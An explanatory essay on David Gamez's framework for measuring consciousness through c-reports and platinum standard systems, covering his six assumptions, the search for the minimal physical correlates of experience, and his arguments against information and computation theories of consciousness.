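# David Gamez's Framework for Measuring Consciousness: C-Reports and Platinum Standard Systems

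## The measurement problem and Gamez's six assumptions

Consciousness here means the stream of experience that begins when a person wakes up and ends when they fall into deep sleep. It includes colours, sounds, tastes and bodily feelings. Neuroscientists and psychologists want to know how this stream relates to the physical brain. Their experiments usually combine two types of measurement, as *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (2021) explains. Third-person measurements come from standard instruments, such as EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, or fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. First-person measurements rely on subjects' access to their own experience, which they might report by describing it aloud or pressing a button. Researchers then look for brain activity that is present when the subject reports a certain experience and absent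 when the subject does not.

The difficulty lies with the first-person measurements, because nobody can observe another person's experience. A researcher hears the words or sees the button move, and infers the experience. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and they often illustrate it with the "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves like a person and describes its experiences but has none. A researcher can check reports against each other for consistency, but not against the experience itself. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for measuring awareness, describes an imaginary "consciousness-meter" that would turn private experience into public data. Researchers have no such instrument and cannot yet conceive of a feasible way to build one.

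David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, proposed that scientists set this problem aside by stating openly what they must assume to treat reports as measurements. *The measurement of consciousness*, a 2014 journal paper he wrote at the University of Sussex, listed six assumptions. A chapter with the same title in his 2018 book *Human and Machine Consciousness* renumbered them and built a larger theory on them. The philosopher David Chalmers anticipated this approach in 1998, when he argued that researchers need principles for interpreting physical systems before any experiment on consciousness can start. In Gamez's version, the science's results are true given the assumptions, and anyone who rejects them has to explain in some other way how consciousness is measured.

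### Reports and platinum standard systems

Gamez calls everything that a subject is conscious of at a given moment a *bubble of experience*. A *c-report* is a physical behaviour that researchers interpret as a report about consciousness. C-reports include speech, writing and button presses, as well as the answers that some patients give in an fMRI scanner by imagining either a game of tennis or a walk around a house. Bets also count, on the assumption that people stake more money on a decision when they are conscious of the information behind it. Lying still and failing to respond counts as a c-report of zero consciousness.

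C-reports measure consciousness indirectly. Gamez points out that this is normal in science, since physicists cannot see particles either and instead study the tracks of bubbles they leave in a chamber. The comparison is limited because physicists already have well-tested theories that connect the tracks to the particles. Experiments on consciousness are supposed to produce such a theory, so researchers have to start by assuming that c-reports are connected to consciousness.

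Gamez uses the term *nc-report* for behaviour that indicates mental content outside consciousness. Suppose a researcher shows a subject a picture for 30 milliseconds in the middle of a sequence of scrambled images. The subject does not experience the picture, but completes word fragments with words related to it, shows a change in skin conductivity, and picks the right picture more often than chance when asked to guess which one appeared. This example condenses many experiments. Jimenez and colleagues trace the pattern to Pierce and Jastrow, who in 1884 tested themselves on small differences in pressure on a finger and guessed correctly well above half the time while reporting no awareness of a difference. Some researchers, however, take above-chance guessing as a sign that the information was conscious, so the line between c-reports and nc-reports depends on what one counts as evidence of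 experience.

A c-report by itself does little to prove that a system is conscious. Gamez gives a thirteen-line computer program that outputs "Yes" when asked "Are you conscious?" and also outputs a claim to be a kitten. To know which c-reports to take seriously, researchers need a *platinum standard system*, a physical system that they assume to be conscious some or all of the time.

The name "platinum standard" refers to the platinum-iridium bar in Paris that once defined the metre. People calibrated rulers against the bar, directly or through other rulers. Nobody could check whether the bar was one metre long, because its length was one metre by definition. Gamez points out in the book's *Endnotes* that if the bar had doubled in size, an object that used to measure 1 metre would have measured 0.5 metres.

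The analogy explains well why a standard cannot be tested, but it is less helpful for understanding what happens if the standard is bad. The bar was one metre long by convention, so nobody could be wrong about its length. Whether a brain has experiences is, on most views, a matter of fact, so an assumption about it can be false. Physicists also replaced the bar and now define the metre by the speed of light. McKilliam argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that this sort of step-by-step refinement faces serious obstacles in consciousness science because access to consciousness is so limited.

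### Four assumptions about reports and brains

The table restates in plain words the six assumptions Gamez lists in the book's *Appendix*. The last column is for readers of the 2014 paper, which lists them in a different order.

| 2018 book | Content | 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | During an experiment, the consciousness of a platinum standard system has a statistical connection to its c-reports | A3 |
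| A2 | During an experiment, the system can report all of its conscious states, and potentially every aspect of them | A4 |
| A3 | Physically identical platinum standard systems have indistinguishable conscious states | A2 |
| A4 | The normally functioning adult human brain is a platinum standard system | A1 |
| A5 | Physical changes have only physical causes | A5 |
| A6 | The physical correlates of a conscious state cause the reports about it | A6 |

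A1 addresses the worry that reports have nothing to do with experience. A subject who says that she sees a red apple might be lying, or her experience might be a private delusion with no bearing on what her body does. Gamez assumes a "functional connection" between experience and report, meaning that the two are not statistically independent. If experiences (C) and reports (R) were independent, the probability of a certain experience occurring with a certain report would be the product of their separate probabilities: P(C, R) = P(C) × P(R). Under A1 this equation fails, so a report gives some information about the experience. A1 sets no minimum strength for the connection and does not make experience the cause of the report. It also applies only during experiments on consciousness. Gamez allows that a system's consciousness could be disconnected from its behaviour in other situations.

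Such a connection could still leave out a lot. A brain might host several consciousnesses, only one of which influences speech. Experience might have features that no one could ever describe. A person who seems unconscious might be conscious and simply fail to remember it. A2 rules out these possibilities for the duration of an experiment. The word "potentially" matters because no one can describe a whole experience as it happens. Consciousness changes several times per second, so the experience has changed by the time a person has spoken the first word of a description. Gamez proposes resetting the subject's experience and asking about one detail at a time. The subject looks at a cross on a screen, a picture replaces the cross for 200 milliseconds, and the subject answers a single yes/no question. Two hundred milliseconds is long enough for the subject to become conscious of the picture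 but too short for an eye movement. The researcher repeats the procedure with new questions until the answers add up to a detailed description. The method is imperfect because a subject's consciousness never returns to exactly the same state.

A3 addresses the puzzle of colour inversion. Two children learn the word "red" while a parent shines 700-nanometre light into their eyes. One child has the experience most people would expect, and the other has the experience the first child would call turquoise. Both learn to say "red" and apply the word to the same objects, so no experiment on their reports reveals the difference. Gamez assumes that consciousness "nomologically supervenes" on the physical system, which means that, under the laws of nature in our universe, experience cannot differ without a physical difference. He does not claim that such a case is inconceivable, and the science does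 not need that stronger claim.

A3 covers only physically identical systems, and no two human brains are identical, so Gamez adds a narrower version, A3a, based on the *CC set*. This is the minimal set of physical structures that is present when a given conscious state is present and absent when it is absent. Under A3a, two people with identical CC sets have indistinguishable experiences, whatever the rest of their brains is like. Whether two people looking at the same tomato have identical CC sets is a question about their brains.

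Researchers also need a system to start from, which under A4 is the normally functioning adult human brain. "Normally functioning" means that the brain is alive, that a doctor would certify it as normal and that it contains no unusual chemicals. Gamez is certain that his own such brain is conscious some of the time, and he infers from A3 that similar brains have similar consciousness. Strictly, this inference needs a further premise, because A3 covers only identical brains. In work from 2011 and 2012, Gamez limited the standard to the awake brain, but he dropped this restriction after deciding to count immobility and unresponsiveness as c-reports of zero consciousness. A4 does not cover infants, birds or computers, though researchers could add systems by making further assumptions. Gamez accepts that some relationships between consciousness and the physical world may never occur in normal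 adult human brains, and that a science based on those brains will miss them.

### How a report can have a physical cause

C-reports are physical events, such as speech vibrating the air or fingers pushing buttons. In everyday language, a person's consciousness causes them. This is a problem if consciousness is not physical, because it is hard to see how something non-physical could move a finger. Assuming that consciousness is a physical or functional process would avoid the problem. Gamez considers it premature to build the science on that assumption, since one attraction of looking for correlations is that researchers with different philosophical views can accept the results.

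To find another way, Gamez needs an exact notion of cause, which he takes from the philosopher Phil Dowe. In Dowe's account, two objects interact causally when their paths through space and time meet and they exchange a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. Gamez calls this *e-causation*. It separates real causes from things that merely accompany them. Suppose that a car travelling at 5 metres per second hits a man and knocks him down. The car e-causes the fall because it passes energy and momentum to the man, and one can follow the exchange down to the atoms of the bumper and of his legs. The engine's temperature also arrives at 5 metres per second in the same collision, but it passes on far too little heat to knock anyone over. It therefore does not e-cause the fall, though it could e-cause a burn.

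A5 is the assumption that the physical world is e-causally closed, so any energy or charge a neuron gains must come from elsewhere in the physical world. Under A5, a non-physical consciousness could not push a neuron over its firing threshold, because doing so would add energy from outside the physical world.

A6 then assumes that the CC set e-causes the report. Light entering the eye sets off a chain of unconscious processing that produces the CC set, which starts a further chain of physical events ending in speech or a button press. Because consciousness has a statistical connection to the CC set, the report can carry information about the experience even if the experience itself causes nothing. This is compatible with physicalism, dualism and epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects. E-causation is difficult to measure in a brain, so Gamez also permits a weaker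 version, A6a, which relies on statistical methods that test whether earlier activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another.

The blood-flow signal in fMRI peaks several seconds after the neurons have fired, often too late to cause the report. A pattern in that signal may help researchers predict consciousness, but A6 excludes it from the CC set. A6 is also easier to challenge with evidence than the other assumptions. Benjamin Libet's controversial experiments, published in 1985, indicated that people become aware of a decision to act only after the brain has begun to prepare the movement. If reports worked in the same way, the correlates of consciousness would occur too late to cause them. Gamez accepts that researchers should reject the framework if they can find no CC set with the right timing. He adds that Libet's timings depended on what subjects reported about their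 experience, and therefore on an assumption like A1.

This neutrality creates a problem if consciousness is not physical. The physical chain from eye to mouth is then complete without it, and a person would say the same words whatever experience accompanied the CC set. Rosseinsky (2015), in *The measurement of consciousness*, a commentary on the 2014 paper and one of the few published criticisms that address Gamez by name, asks how much scientific confidence anyone can then place in the intuition that reports reflect the details of experience. A6 explains where reports come from but not why they should be accurate, so the framework relies on A1 and A2 for accuracy.

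### The dispute over unreportable experience

A2 is the most contested of the six assumptions. Gamez acknowledges that it rules out panpsychism, the view that all matter is conscious, because under panpsychism a brain would have experiences even when its stillness counts as a report of zero consciousness. He thinks A2 is probably also incompatible with a 1999 proposal by the neurobiologists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels that many small "micro-consciousnesses" exist throughout the brain.

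The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for report, reasoning and action. He argues that we can experience more than we can access. In the 2014 paper, Gamez grants that the two might be conceptually separable. But in the 2018 endnotes, he argues that inaccessible experience never appears in c-reports, so everything Block has written about it is "meaningless or false". This goes too far, because Block can infer inaccessible experience from other evidence without relying on reports of it. Gamez himself allows inferences of that kind once experiments have identified the correlates of reportable consciousness.

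Some of the best-known evidence in this debate also fits A2 quite well. In 1960 George Sperling flashed grids of letters at subjects for a fraction of a second. They could name only about four letters, although they felt that they had seen them all. When a tone just after the grid vanished indicated which row to read out, they could name most of the letters in that row, whichever row it was. Subjects could therefore have reported any part of the grid, though not all of it. A2 requires no more than this, and Gamez compares his idea of potential report to Block's own notion of "cognitive accessibility". A2 does exclude experience that no question could bring out.

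Gamez's defence of A2 starts from the fact that most of the experiments are contrastive, meaning that they compare the brain in a conscious condition with the brain in an unconscious one. The comparison is meaningless if the supposedly unconscious brain is conscious but cannot report or remember it. The same applies to binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the subject sees them alternately. Researchers treat the picture that the subject does not currently see as unconscious. If a second consciousness in the same brain were seeing it but could not report it, they would have found a correlate of only part of the brain's consciousness. Gamez also stresses that A2 holds only during experiments, and writes that inaccessible experience is possible and even likely elsewhere.

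This shows that contrastive experiments need something like A2, but not that A2 is true. Gamez calls the assumption a condition of possibility for the research, but such a condition can fail, in which case the research does not work. Restricting the assumption to experiments does little to support it. People have the same kind of brain inside a scanner as outside it, so if unreportable experience is likely in ordinary life, it is not clear why it should stop when the experiment begins.

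The experiments also do not need all of A2. In the endnotes, Gamez describes an exception involving a hypothetical brain with two identical structures, both linked to consciousness, of which only one is connected to speech. If the two always occurred together, researchers would wrongly take the pair as the correlate. If the structure without that connection varied independently, they could rule it out, identify the correct correlate from the reports, and later conclude that the excluded structure is conscious too. This conclusion would contradict A1, A2 and A6, although researchers would have relied on all three to reach it. Contrastive experiments can apparently still work when some experience is unreportable, as long as that experience does not vary with the reportable kind.

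Rosseinsky's objection describes a case in which an early visual area encodes a scene in fine detail and passes a coarser version to a later area, and only the later area feeds into speech. Experience might depend on the early area and be richer than anything the subject can report, or it might depend on the later area and be as coarse as the report. Brain activity and reports are the same either way, so an experiment that compares them cannot show which is true. A researcher who accepts A2 will nevertheless conclude, with what Rosseinsky calls false certainty, that the later area is the correlate of consciousness.

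Gamez also recommends a method that could introduce the error, which is to compare seeing an object with imagining it and look for the activity common to both. If experience depends on both areas but imagination activates only the later one, the comparison will wrongly eliminate the early area. Rosseinsky objects that A2 settles by assumption a controversy that many researchers would like to settle by experiment, though he does not claim that the framework is inconsistent. The controversy continues. *Consciousness science*, a survey of the field by Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), lists recurrent processing theory among the leading theories. According to that theory, feedback within the visual cortex can be enough for an experience that the subject has no cognitive access to.

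Recent work on measurement deals with the same dependence on reports, though it does not address Gamez's assumption directly. Most researchers still trust reports. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) cites a 2022 survey in which consciousness scientists placed substantially more confidence in introspective reports than in behavioural or neural measures. Jimenez and colleagues are more critical. They note that a report-based measure can capture all of consciousness only if every mental state is at least potentially reportable. This condition is close to A2, and they think it is far from true, mainly because people differ in how confident they need to be before saying they saw something. "I saw nothing" may therefore mean "I was not confident enough". This is a serious problem in the laboratory, but it counts more against the accuracy of actual reports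 than against A2, since a cautious subject could have answered differently.

The way subjects are asked to report also affects the results. In a 2010 experiment by Sandberg and colleagues, subjects identified briefly shown, masked images and then rated how clearly they had seen them, rated their confidence, or placed a bet. Subjects who chose the lowest clarity rating performed closer to chance than subjects who chose the lowest level on the other two scales, which suggests that confidence ratings and bets lead researchers to overestimate unconscious perception. All three are c-reports in Gamez's sense, and A1 includes no rule for choosing among them.

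Reporting can also distort the brain data. Cleeremans and colleagues list report and memory among the processes that researchers may mistake for consciousness itself. In one fMRI study that Jimenez and colleagues describe, activity spread across the whole brain when subjects reported what they saw. Without reports, the frontal lobe was not activated, although the researchers could still decode from it whether the stimulus had been visible. Such findings have encouraged "no-report" experiments, in which researchers track an involuntary bodily sign, such as a reflexive eye movement, instead of asking for a report. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) point out in *Falsification and consciousness* that researchers first have to establish how the eye movement correlates with what subjects report. That calibration relies on reportable experience, so it does not show how the eye would move during an experience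 that nobody could report.

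## Testing a theory on human brains and applying it to altered brains and bats

Assumptions A1 to A6 let researchers treat a report from a normal adult brain as a measurement. To build a theory from such measurements, they first have to establish what a person experiences at one moment, which passes too quickly to describe in ordinary speech. Gamez asks readers to look in a mirror and describe their consciousness at an exact time on the clock. They have to rely on memory, which keeps a faded version of what they saw, little of the sounds and bodily feelings, and some details from before or after that moment. Looking again does not recover the original experience, because people see sharply only in an area about the size of two thumbnails at arm's length. A second look at one's nose therefore produces a new experience with the nose in focus.

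This is why Gamez has the experimenter flash the same picture repeatedly and ask one yes/no question each time. The cross shown before the picture keeps the subject's eyes on the same part of it in every trial, and the sudden flash makes the subject less likely to be thinking of something else.

The answers describe a single experience only if every trial produced nearly the same one, and Gamez accepts that experimenters can reset only some types of experience. The question can also affect the experience. In his example, the subject knows before the picture appears that she should press a button if she sees a small red square in the bottom left corner, so she will probably pay more attention to that corner. Asking afterwards, as Sperling did with his tones, avoids this but relies briefly on memory.

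Researchers then convert the answers into a *c-description*, a formal description of the conscious state. Everyday language is too vague, cannot be used as input to equations, and has no words for a bat's experiences. Gamez suggests using either a mathematical structure or a markup language such as XML, in which the entry for a square could contain its colour and position. He thinks both ideas are at a very early stage.

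The physical side needs a formal description too. A *p-description* describes a physical structure precisely enough to settle whether it is present in any given system. Physicists and chemists have such descriptions for electromagnetic fields and molecules, but biologists often rely on context. They recognise a neuron as a certain kind of cell in an animal's brain, which is enough to tell it apart from the cells around it. In *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness*, a chapter of the 2018 book, Gamez asks whether a neuron would still be a neuron without its nucleus but with a chrome skeleton and a resting potential of 100 volts. Biologists have no definition that settles this, which matters little for research on human brains but prevents researchers from applying a theory about neurons to synthetic neurons.

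### Finding the physical correlates

With both kinds of description, researchers can look for the CC set of a conscious state, its minimal physical correlate. Gamez imagines a subject who sees a red square, hears a loud tone and receives an electric shock, a combination so absorbing that it produces the same experience on many occasions. Each time, researchers record her neurons' firing, electromagnetic waves, blood movements and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. If one firing pattern always accompanies the experience, it might be the whole CC set, or it might matter only when there is blood around the neurons. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the experience occurs with both the pattern and blood, with each alone and with neither.

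Gamez extends this to an invented system with only four physical features, A to D, which could be, for example, dopamine, haemoglobin or synchronised firing. Two conscious states, c1 and c2, can occur separately or together. The system has sixteen possible physical states, but the table below has only eight rows because D never changes the result.

| A | B | C | D | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
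| absent | absent | absent | either | no | no |
| absent | absent | present | either | no | yes |
| absent | present | absent | either | no | no |
| absent | present | present | either | no | yes |
| present | absent | absent | either | no | no |
| present | absent | present | either | no | yes |
| present | present | absent | either | yes | no |
| present | present | present | either | yes | yes |

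State c1 occurs exactly when A and B are both present, so its CC set is {A, B}. State c2 occurs whenever C is present, so its CC set is {C}. D belongs to neither set. The method depends on having every row, because if A and B had always appeared together, nobody could tell whether c1 requires both of them or only one. The number of combinations doubles with each new candidate, so twenty candidates would produce more than a million.

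The studies Gamez reviewed in 2018 were far from this standard. They had identified brain areas and features of neural activity that might belong to CC sets, but none had tried to show that neural activity is sufficient without any contribution from glia, electromagnetic waves or haemoglobin.

### A theory and its tests

There are far too many conscious states for researchers to find the CC set of each one. They need a *c-theory*, a compact mathematical rule that converts p-descriptions into c-descriptions and back. Gamez invents an example in which the firing rate of one neuron goes with the intensity of a single point of red light:

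ln(r) = 2i

Here r is the firing rate in hertz and i is the intensity of the light in the subject's experience. At 7 Hz, ln(r) is about 1.95, so the intensity is about 0.97. An intensity of 1.5 means ln(r) is 3, so the rate is about 20 Hz. Each doubling of the firing rate adds about 0.35 to the intensity. The equation covers states that nobody has measured yet, and experiments could show that it is wrong. The intensity values are only illustrative, because researchers still have to work out how to derive them from reports.

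Gamez thinks the laws in a real c-theory could run to thousands of pages of differential equations, and he proposes using machine learning to find them. He wants the results written as equations, rather than left as the weights of a neural network, so that people can check at least parts of them.

Gamez (2018), in *Predictions and Deductions about Consciousness*, describes how to test a c-theory in both directions. A test that goes from the brain to the experience has six steps:

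1. Measure the aspect of the brain that the theory refers to, such as the neuron's firing rate.
2. Convert the measurement into a p-description.
3. Use the c-theory to calculate a c-description from it.
4. Obtain a c-report from the subject.
5. Convert the report into a second c-description.
6. Compare the two c-descriptions.

A test that goes from the experience to the brain also has six steps:

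1. Obtain a c-report from the subject.
2. Convert the report into a c-description.
3. Use the c-theory to calculate a p-description from it.
4. Measure the relevant aspect of the brain.
5. Convert the measurement into a second p-description.
6. Compare the two p-descriptions.

If the subject reports a red light of intensity 1.5, for example, the neuron should be firing at about 20 Hz. A mismatch in either direction means researchers should revise or drop the theory.

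Gamez suggests that subjects could also make the comparison themselves, by entering a virtual reality scene built from the calculated c-description and reporting whether it resembles their earlier experience. This would work mainly for sensory experiences, since virtual reality offers little control over emotions and bodily feelings. Subjects would also have to remember the earlier experience, and research on change blindness (people's failure to notice large changes in what they see) suggests that they cannot do so accurately.

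Passing these tests shows that the neuron's firing rate and the red light are correlated, but not that the firing rate is enough on its own. Every test takes place in a brain that also contains blood, glia and cerebrospinal fluid, and the equation might hold only when they are present.

### Natural experiments and the brain with a chip

Researchers would have to remove blood or glia to learn whether they matter, and they could not interpret the result within the framework. In a *natural experiment*, such as an EEG recording, the subject's brain remains a platinum standard system throughout. In an *unnatural experiment*, the researcher alters the brain so that it is no longer a platinum standard system, by removing material, replacing parts or adding unusual chemicals such as LSD. A1 to A6 then no longer apply, and the subject's behaviour no longer counts as a measurement of consciousness.

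The same rule applies to a well-known thought experiment in which a chip replaces part of a person's brain and does exactly the same job. Some have proposed it as a way to test whether consciousness depends on the brain's functions or on its biological material. Gamez argues that the experiment proves nothing, even though the patient continues to say that tomatoes look red. These words don't show that the experience has survived, because the patient's brain is now a hybrid of neurons and silicon, and nobody has assumed that the speech of such a system reports its experience. What the patient would say was also certain in advance, because a functionally equivalent chip by definition leaves behaviour unchanged.

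Gamez (2018) argues in *Human and Machine Consciousness* that a patient with the chip who had lost half of their visual experience could not notice the loss, because the chip would leave their thoughts and speech exactly as they were. He compares this to anosognosia, a condition in which some people who are paralysed on one side insist that their body works perfectly. Other people can see that a patient with anosognosia is mistaken, but no observer could detect the change in the patient with the chip, whose sight and body would work normally.

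David Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement is harder to answer. Neurons die all the time without anyone doubting that the brain is conscious, so replacing one with silicon should not matter either. The same reasoning applies to each further neuron until the whole brain is silicon. Gamez replies that even one neuron can be important, for instance because it encodes an abstract concept. If it belongs to a CC set, replacing it could alter the experience. So a small replacement might matter, but this reply does not establish how many replacements it takes before a brain stops being a platinum standard system.

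Researchers could add brains with chips to the list of platinum standard systems. The experiment would then be natural and the patient's reports would count as evidence, but only because the researchers had assumed what they wanted to find out. Gamez equates this step with assuming functionalism, the view that consciousness depends only on the functions a system carries out. He overstates the assumption when the chip is in an area that has nothing to do with consciousness, because someone who rejects functionalism could still accept that the patient is conscious.

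Excluding unnatural experiments leaves permanent gaps in the evidence. A brain cannot function normally without blood, so the table's rows for brains without blood stay empty. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a CC set consists of a firing pattern alone, the pattern plus haemoglobin, or the pattern plus haemoglobin and cerebrospinal fluid. They also cannot test whether the neurons have to be biological.

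The rule also affects methods scientists already use. Anaesthetics such as propofol let them compare a conscious brain with an apparently unconscious one, but a drug might only paralyse the body and block memory. Gamez would examine each drug separately and accept the brain as a platinum standard system if the drug is unlikely to affect memory or reporting. In 2014, Gamez also recommended disabling brain areas with lesions or magnetic pulses to see whether those areas are correlated with consciousness. Under the 2018 rule, researchers would apparently need a further assumption to interpret reports from a brain with lesions.

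All this depends on what counts as a normally functioning brain. In *Conclusion*, the book's final chapter, Gamez (2018) admits that "there are no natural boundaries" and that researchers have to rely on intuition and imagination, which he had tried to keep out of the science as far as possible. For example, the standard excludes brains with unusual chemicals, yet Gamez lists caffeine next to LSD among the chemicals that can make experience more intense. A subject who has drunk coffee presumably still qualifies, but the definition does not explain why.

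### Predictions and deductions

A c-theory can also describe the consciousness of systems outside the platinum standard. Gamez uses *prediction* only for descriptions of platinum standard systems, which researchers can check against measurements. He calls a description a *deduction* if nobody can measure the system's consciousness. More data about the system can never confirm or refute a deduction, which is only as credible as the theory behind it.

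For example, researchers could measure a bat's brain, write a p-description and use a well-tested c-theory to calculate a c-description of the bat's experience, but they would have no trustworthy c-report to compare it with. The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat, and Gamez treats this as a problem about human imagination. The c-description could be complete and accurate even if people could not imagine the experience.

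Patients with brain damage who can speak may give wrong reports. For example, people with Anton-Babinski syndrome are blind but claim that they can see. When a patient is silent, the damage may have destroyed consciousness, or only memory and the ability to report. Some patients can answer questions in a scanner by imagining tennis. Strictly, even these answers count as measurements only if researchers assume that the patient's brain is a platinum standard system, which Gamez allows them to do case by case. Otherwise, they have to deduce the patient's consciousness from the state of the brain.

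The reliability of a deduction depends on the system's *physical context*, which is everything in the system apart from the CC set that the theory uses. A *conservative deduction* is about a system with approximately the same physical context as the brains on which researchers tested the theory, and a *liberal deduction* is about a system with a different one. For example, a theory might link experience to neuron firing patterns. A damaged human brain, an infant's brain and possibly a bat's brain contain mostly the same materials as a normal adult brain, so it does not matter if the theory has left out something essential, such as blood. Deductions about a snail or neurons in a Petri dish are liberal because these systems lack some of those materials. Gamez considers conservative deductions as believable as the theory itself and has less confidence in liberal ones. He acknowledges that the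 distinction needs a more precise definition, because normal brains also differ from one another.

Gamez also claims that all well-tested theories should make the same conservative deductions, since an experiment could settle any disagreement. This is doubtful for bats. A bat's brain might share the human physical context but still contain firing patterns for echolocation that never occur in people. Two theories could match on every human pattern but differ on these, and no experiment on a human brain would show which was right. Even ln(r) = 2i might fail at 200 Hz if researchers had tested it only up to 50 Hz.

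### Two theories that fit the same data

Liberal deductions face a further problem, which Gamez illustrates with another invented system. It has four structures, A to D, and a conscious state c7. D is a passive material, such as cerebrospinal fluid, that researchers cannot remove in a natural experiment. In the human data, c7 occurs whenever B and C are both present, whether or not A is. Theory t1 links c7 to B and C, while theory t2 links it to B, C and D.

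| B and C | D | c7 in human experiments | c7 under t1 | c7 under t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both present | present | yes | yes | yes |
| one or both absent | present | no | no | no |
| both present | absent | unknown | yes | no |
| one or both absent | absent | unknown | no | no |

Both theories pass every test on humans because D is always present in human brains. They disagree about a system that has B and C but lacks D, which is in state c7 according to t1 but not according to t2. Gamez suggests that researchers might prefer the deductions of t2 if it had performed better in experiments, but it cannot have done so in this example because both theories make the same predictions about every human brain. He also says that scientists will accept the most compact and accurate theory as correct, which would favour t1. But t1's simplicity is not evidence that cerebrospinal fluid is irrelevant.

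If researchers are only curious, Gamez is content for them to state both answers. If the answer affects how the system is treated, he thinks they could treat it as conscious whenever any reliable theory implies that it is. This rule is cautious, but it gives the most influence to theories that require the fewest structures, because they count the most systems as conscious.

Researchers could also remove the disagreement by adopting three optional assumptions, A7 to A9, which exclude materials or patterns from CC sets when natural experiments cannot establish whether they matter. A7 excludes passive materials, such as haemoglobin that is simply present. A8 excludes patterns that occur in both the conscious and the unconscious brain. When a pattern appears in several materials at once, A9 keeps it only in the material where it is strongest. In Gamez's example, a pattern has strength 7 in neurons,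 5 in glia and 8 in electromagnetic waves, so the CC set contains only the wave pattern.

A7 eliminates D from the earlier example, which leaves t1. If researchers adopt all three assumptions and accept a c-theory as true on that basis, the physical context no longer matters, so there is no longer a distinction between conservative and liberal deductions. A deduction about a snail is then as valid as one about a damaged human brain.

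The drawback is that assumptions chosen to keep theories compact also determine which systems count as conscious. Gamez acknowledges that A7 to A9 go beyond the evidence, that researchers should not apply them rigidly, and that CC sets might contain things these assumptions exclude. A9 is especially hard to justify. In the example, a small difference in strength ties the experience to electromagnetic waves, so a system with the same firing pattern but without the wave pattern would count as unconscious. Scientists also have no common scale for such comparisons, since they measure electromagnetic field patterns in volts and blood flow in centimetres per second.

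## A brain simulated on a digital computer: the case against computation and information

Suppose scientists scan a dead person's brain in full detail and simulate it on a digital computer. The computer calculates when each neuron would have fired, and its loudspeaker plays descriptions of the taste of coffee like those the person used to give. In *Machine Consciousness*, Gamez calls it "extremely unlikely" that the simulation would have any experience at all. Some people expect it to have the person's experiences, and hope to survive death by "uploading" themselves this way.

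The simulation's speech cannot show whether it is conscious, because nobody has assumed that a computer is a platinum standard system. Gamez suggests that researchers could still try out the automated search for c-theories on a simulated brain, which they can rewind and rewire, but they would then have to test the results on people.

Gamez doubts that a brain simulated on a digital computer would be conscious, because the computer has completely different electromagnetic fields from a brain and lacks the biological materials that might belong to a CC set. He compares a model of a CC set to a model of a river, since the model river is not wet. Nobody knows which of the brain's materials matter, so only an atom-for-atom copy would be certain to be conscious. If researchers learned that only electromagnetic fields matter, they could reproduce the brain's field patterns in a machine without knowing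 which patterns are correlated with consciousness. The machine would still be a copy, so if the original brain were alive, its consciousness would stay in that brain.

The river comparison works only if experience is like wetness. A simulated calculator really adds, and many researchers think experience is more like adding because it depends on the brain's information or computations, which a computer could reproduce. Experiments are unlikely to decide between these views, because researchers cannot replace the brain's materials and still treat its reports as measurements. Gamez describes one natural experiment that would help in *Information Theories of Consciousness*. If an information pattern moved from the neurons to the glia and the experience stayed the same, the material would seem not to matter. But he sees no reason to expect this, so his case against information and computation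 relies on argument rather than experiment.

### Four constraints on a CC set

Gamez sets four constraints on what a CC set can contain. He derives them partly from A1 to A6 and partly from the requirements of scientific method.

| Constraint | What it rests on | Why information fails it, according to Gamez |
|---|---|---|
| C1: a CC set does not depend on an observer | A person's consciousness is real, however others interpret it | Information appears only when someone chooses a way to read it |
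| C2: its members are intrinsic properties | A3a: identical CC sets go with indistinguishable experiences, wherever they occur | The way of reading usually comes from outside the system |
| C3: a non-conscious system does not contain it | The meaning of a perfect correlation: the CC set never occurs without the experience | People can read the same pattern from an unconscious brain |
| C4: it e-causes c-reports | A6 | A new way of reading changes no physical event |

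Gamez cites no assumption for C1, but A3 supports it. Reinterpreting a brain leaves it physically the same, so under A3 its experience stays the same too. C2 excludes properties such as a neuron's distance from the North Pole. C4 requires only that some part of the CC set causes the report.

### Reading "red" or "ruin" from the same memory

An *information c-theory* links experience to a pattern of information in any material. If a pattern in someone's neurons is linked to an experience, a set of traffic lights with the same pattern should have that experience too. Gamez objects that physical things contain no information until someone applies an *interface*, which specifies which material to measure, what type of information to look for, and how to extract it from the measurements.

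In *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, Gamez uses the example of 24 memory cells in a computer. He counts a voltage above 0.75 volts as 1 and a lower voltage as 0, which gives a string of 24 bits. He then supposes that the string changes as the computer runs, and interprets the change in two ways.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 011100100110010101100100 | 011100110111010101101110 |
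| As three 8-bit numbers | 114, 101, 100 | 115, 117, 110 |
| In ASCII, a standard code for letters | red | sun |
| As four 6-bit numbers | 28, 38, 21, 36 | 28, 55, 21, 46 |
| In a code chosen for the example | ruin | raid |

The computer has turned "red" into "sun" for one reader and "ruin" into "raid" for another, and Gamez holds that neither reading is the correct one. The bits also depend on the voltage threshold someone chooses. With a threshold of 0.55 volts, the original voltages give a different string, which spells "blue" in another 6-bit code. Gamez accepts that the physical system fixes the result once someone has chosen the interface.

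Two researchers who study the same conscious state with different interfaces could find different information patterns. Choosing one pattern over the other would be subjective, which C1 forbids, and nobody could test the infinite number of alternatives. Gamez adds that a custom interface could extract almost any pattern from almost anything, including the text of *Madame Bovary* from the lines on a face. An unconscious brain would then contain every pattern found in a conscious one, contrary to C3. Information also conflicts with C4, because swapping the 1s and 0s changes all the information but leaves the computer's behaviour unchanged.

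The letters that the bits stand for clearly depend on the reader, but a theory of consciousness doesn't have to mention letters. A computer's circuits respond differently to high and low voltages, and this difference affects what the machine does next, whatever the bits stand for, so a threshold that ignores it describes the machine badly. In the *Madame Bovary* case, the novel comes almost entirely from the interface rather than the face. If only patterns that the system's own parts respond to count, an unconscious brain might not contain them all, and the argument from C3 fails.

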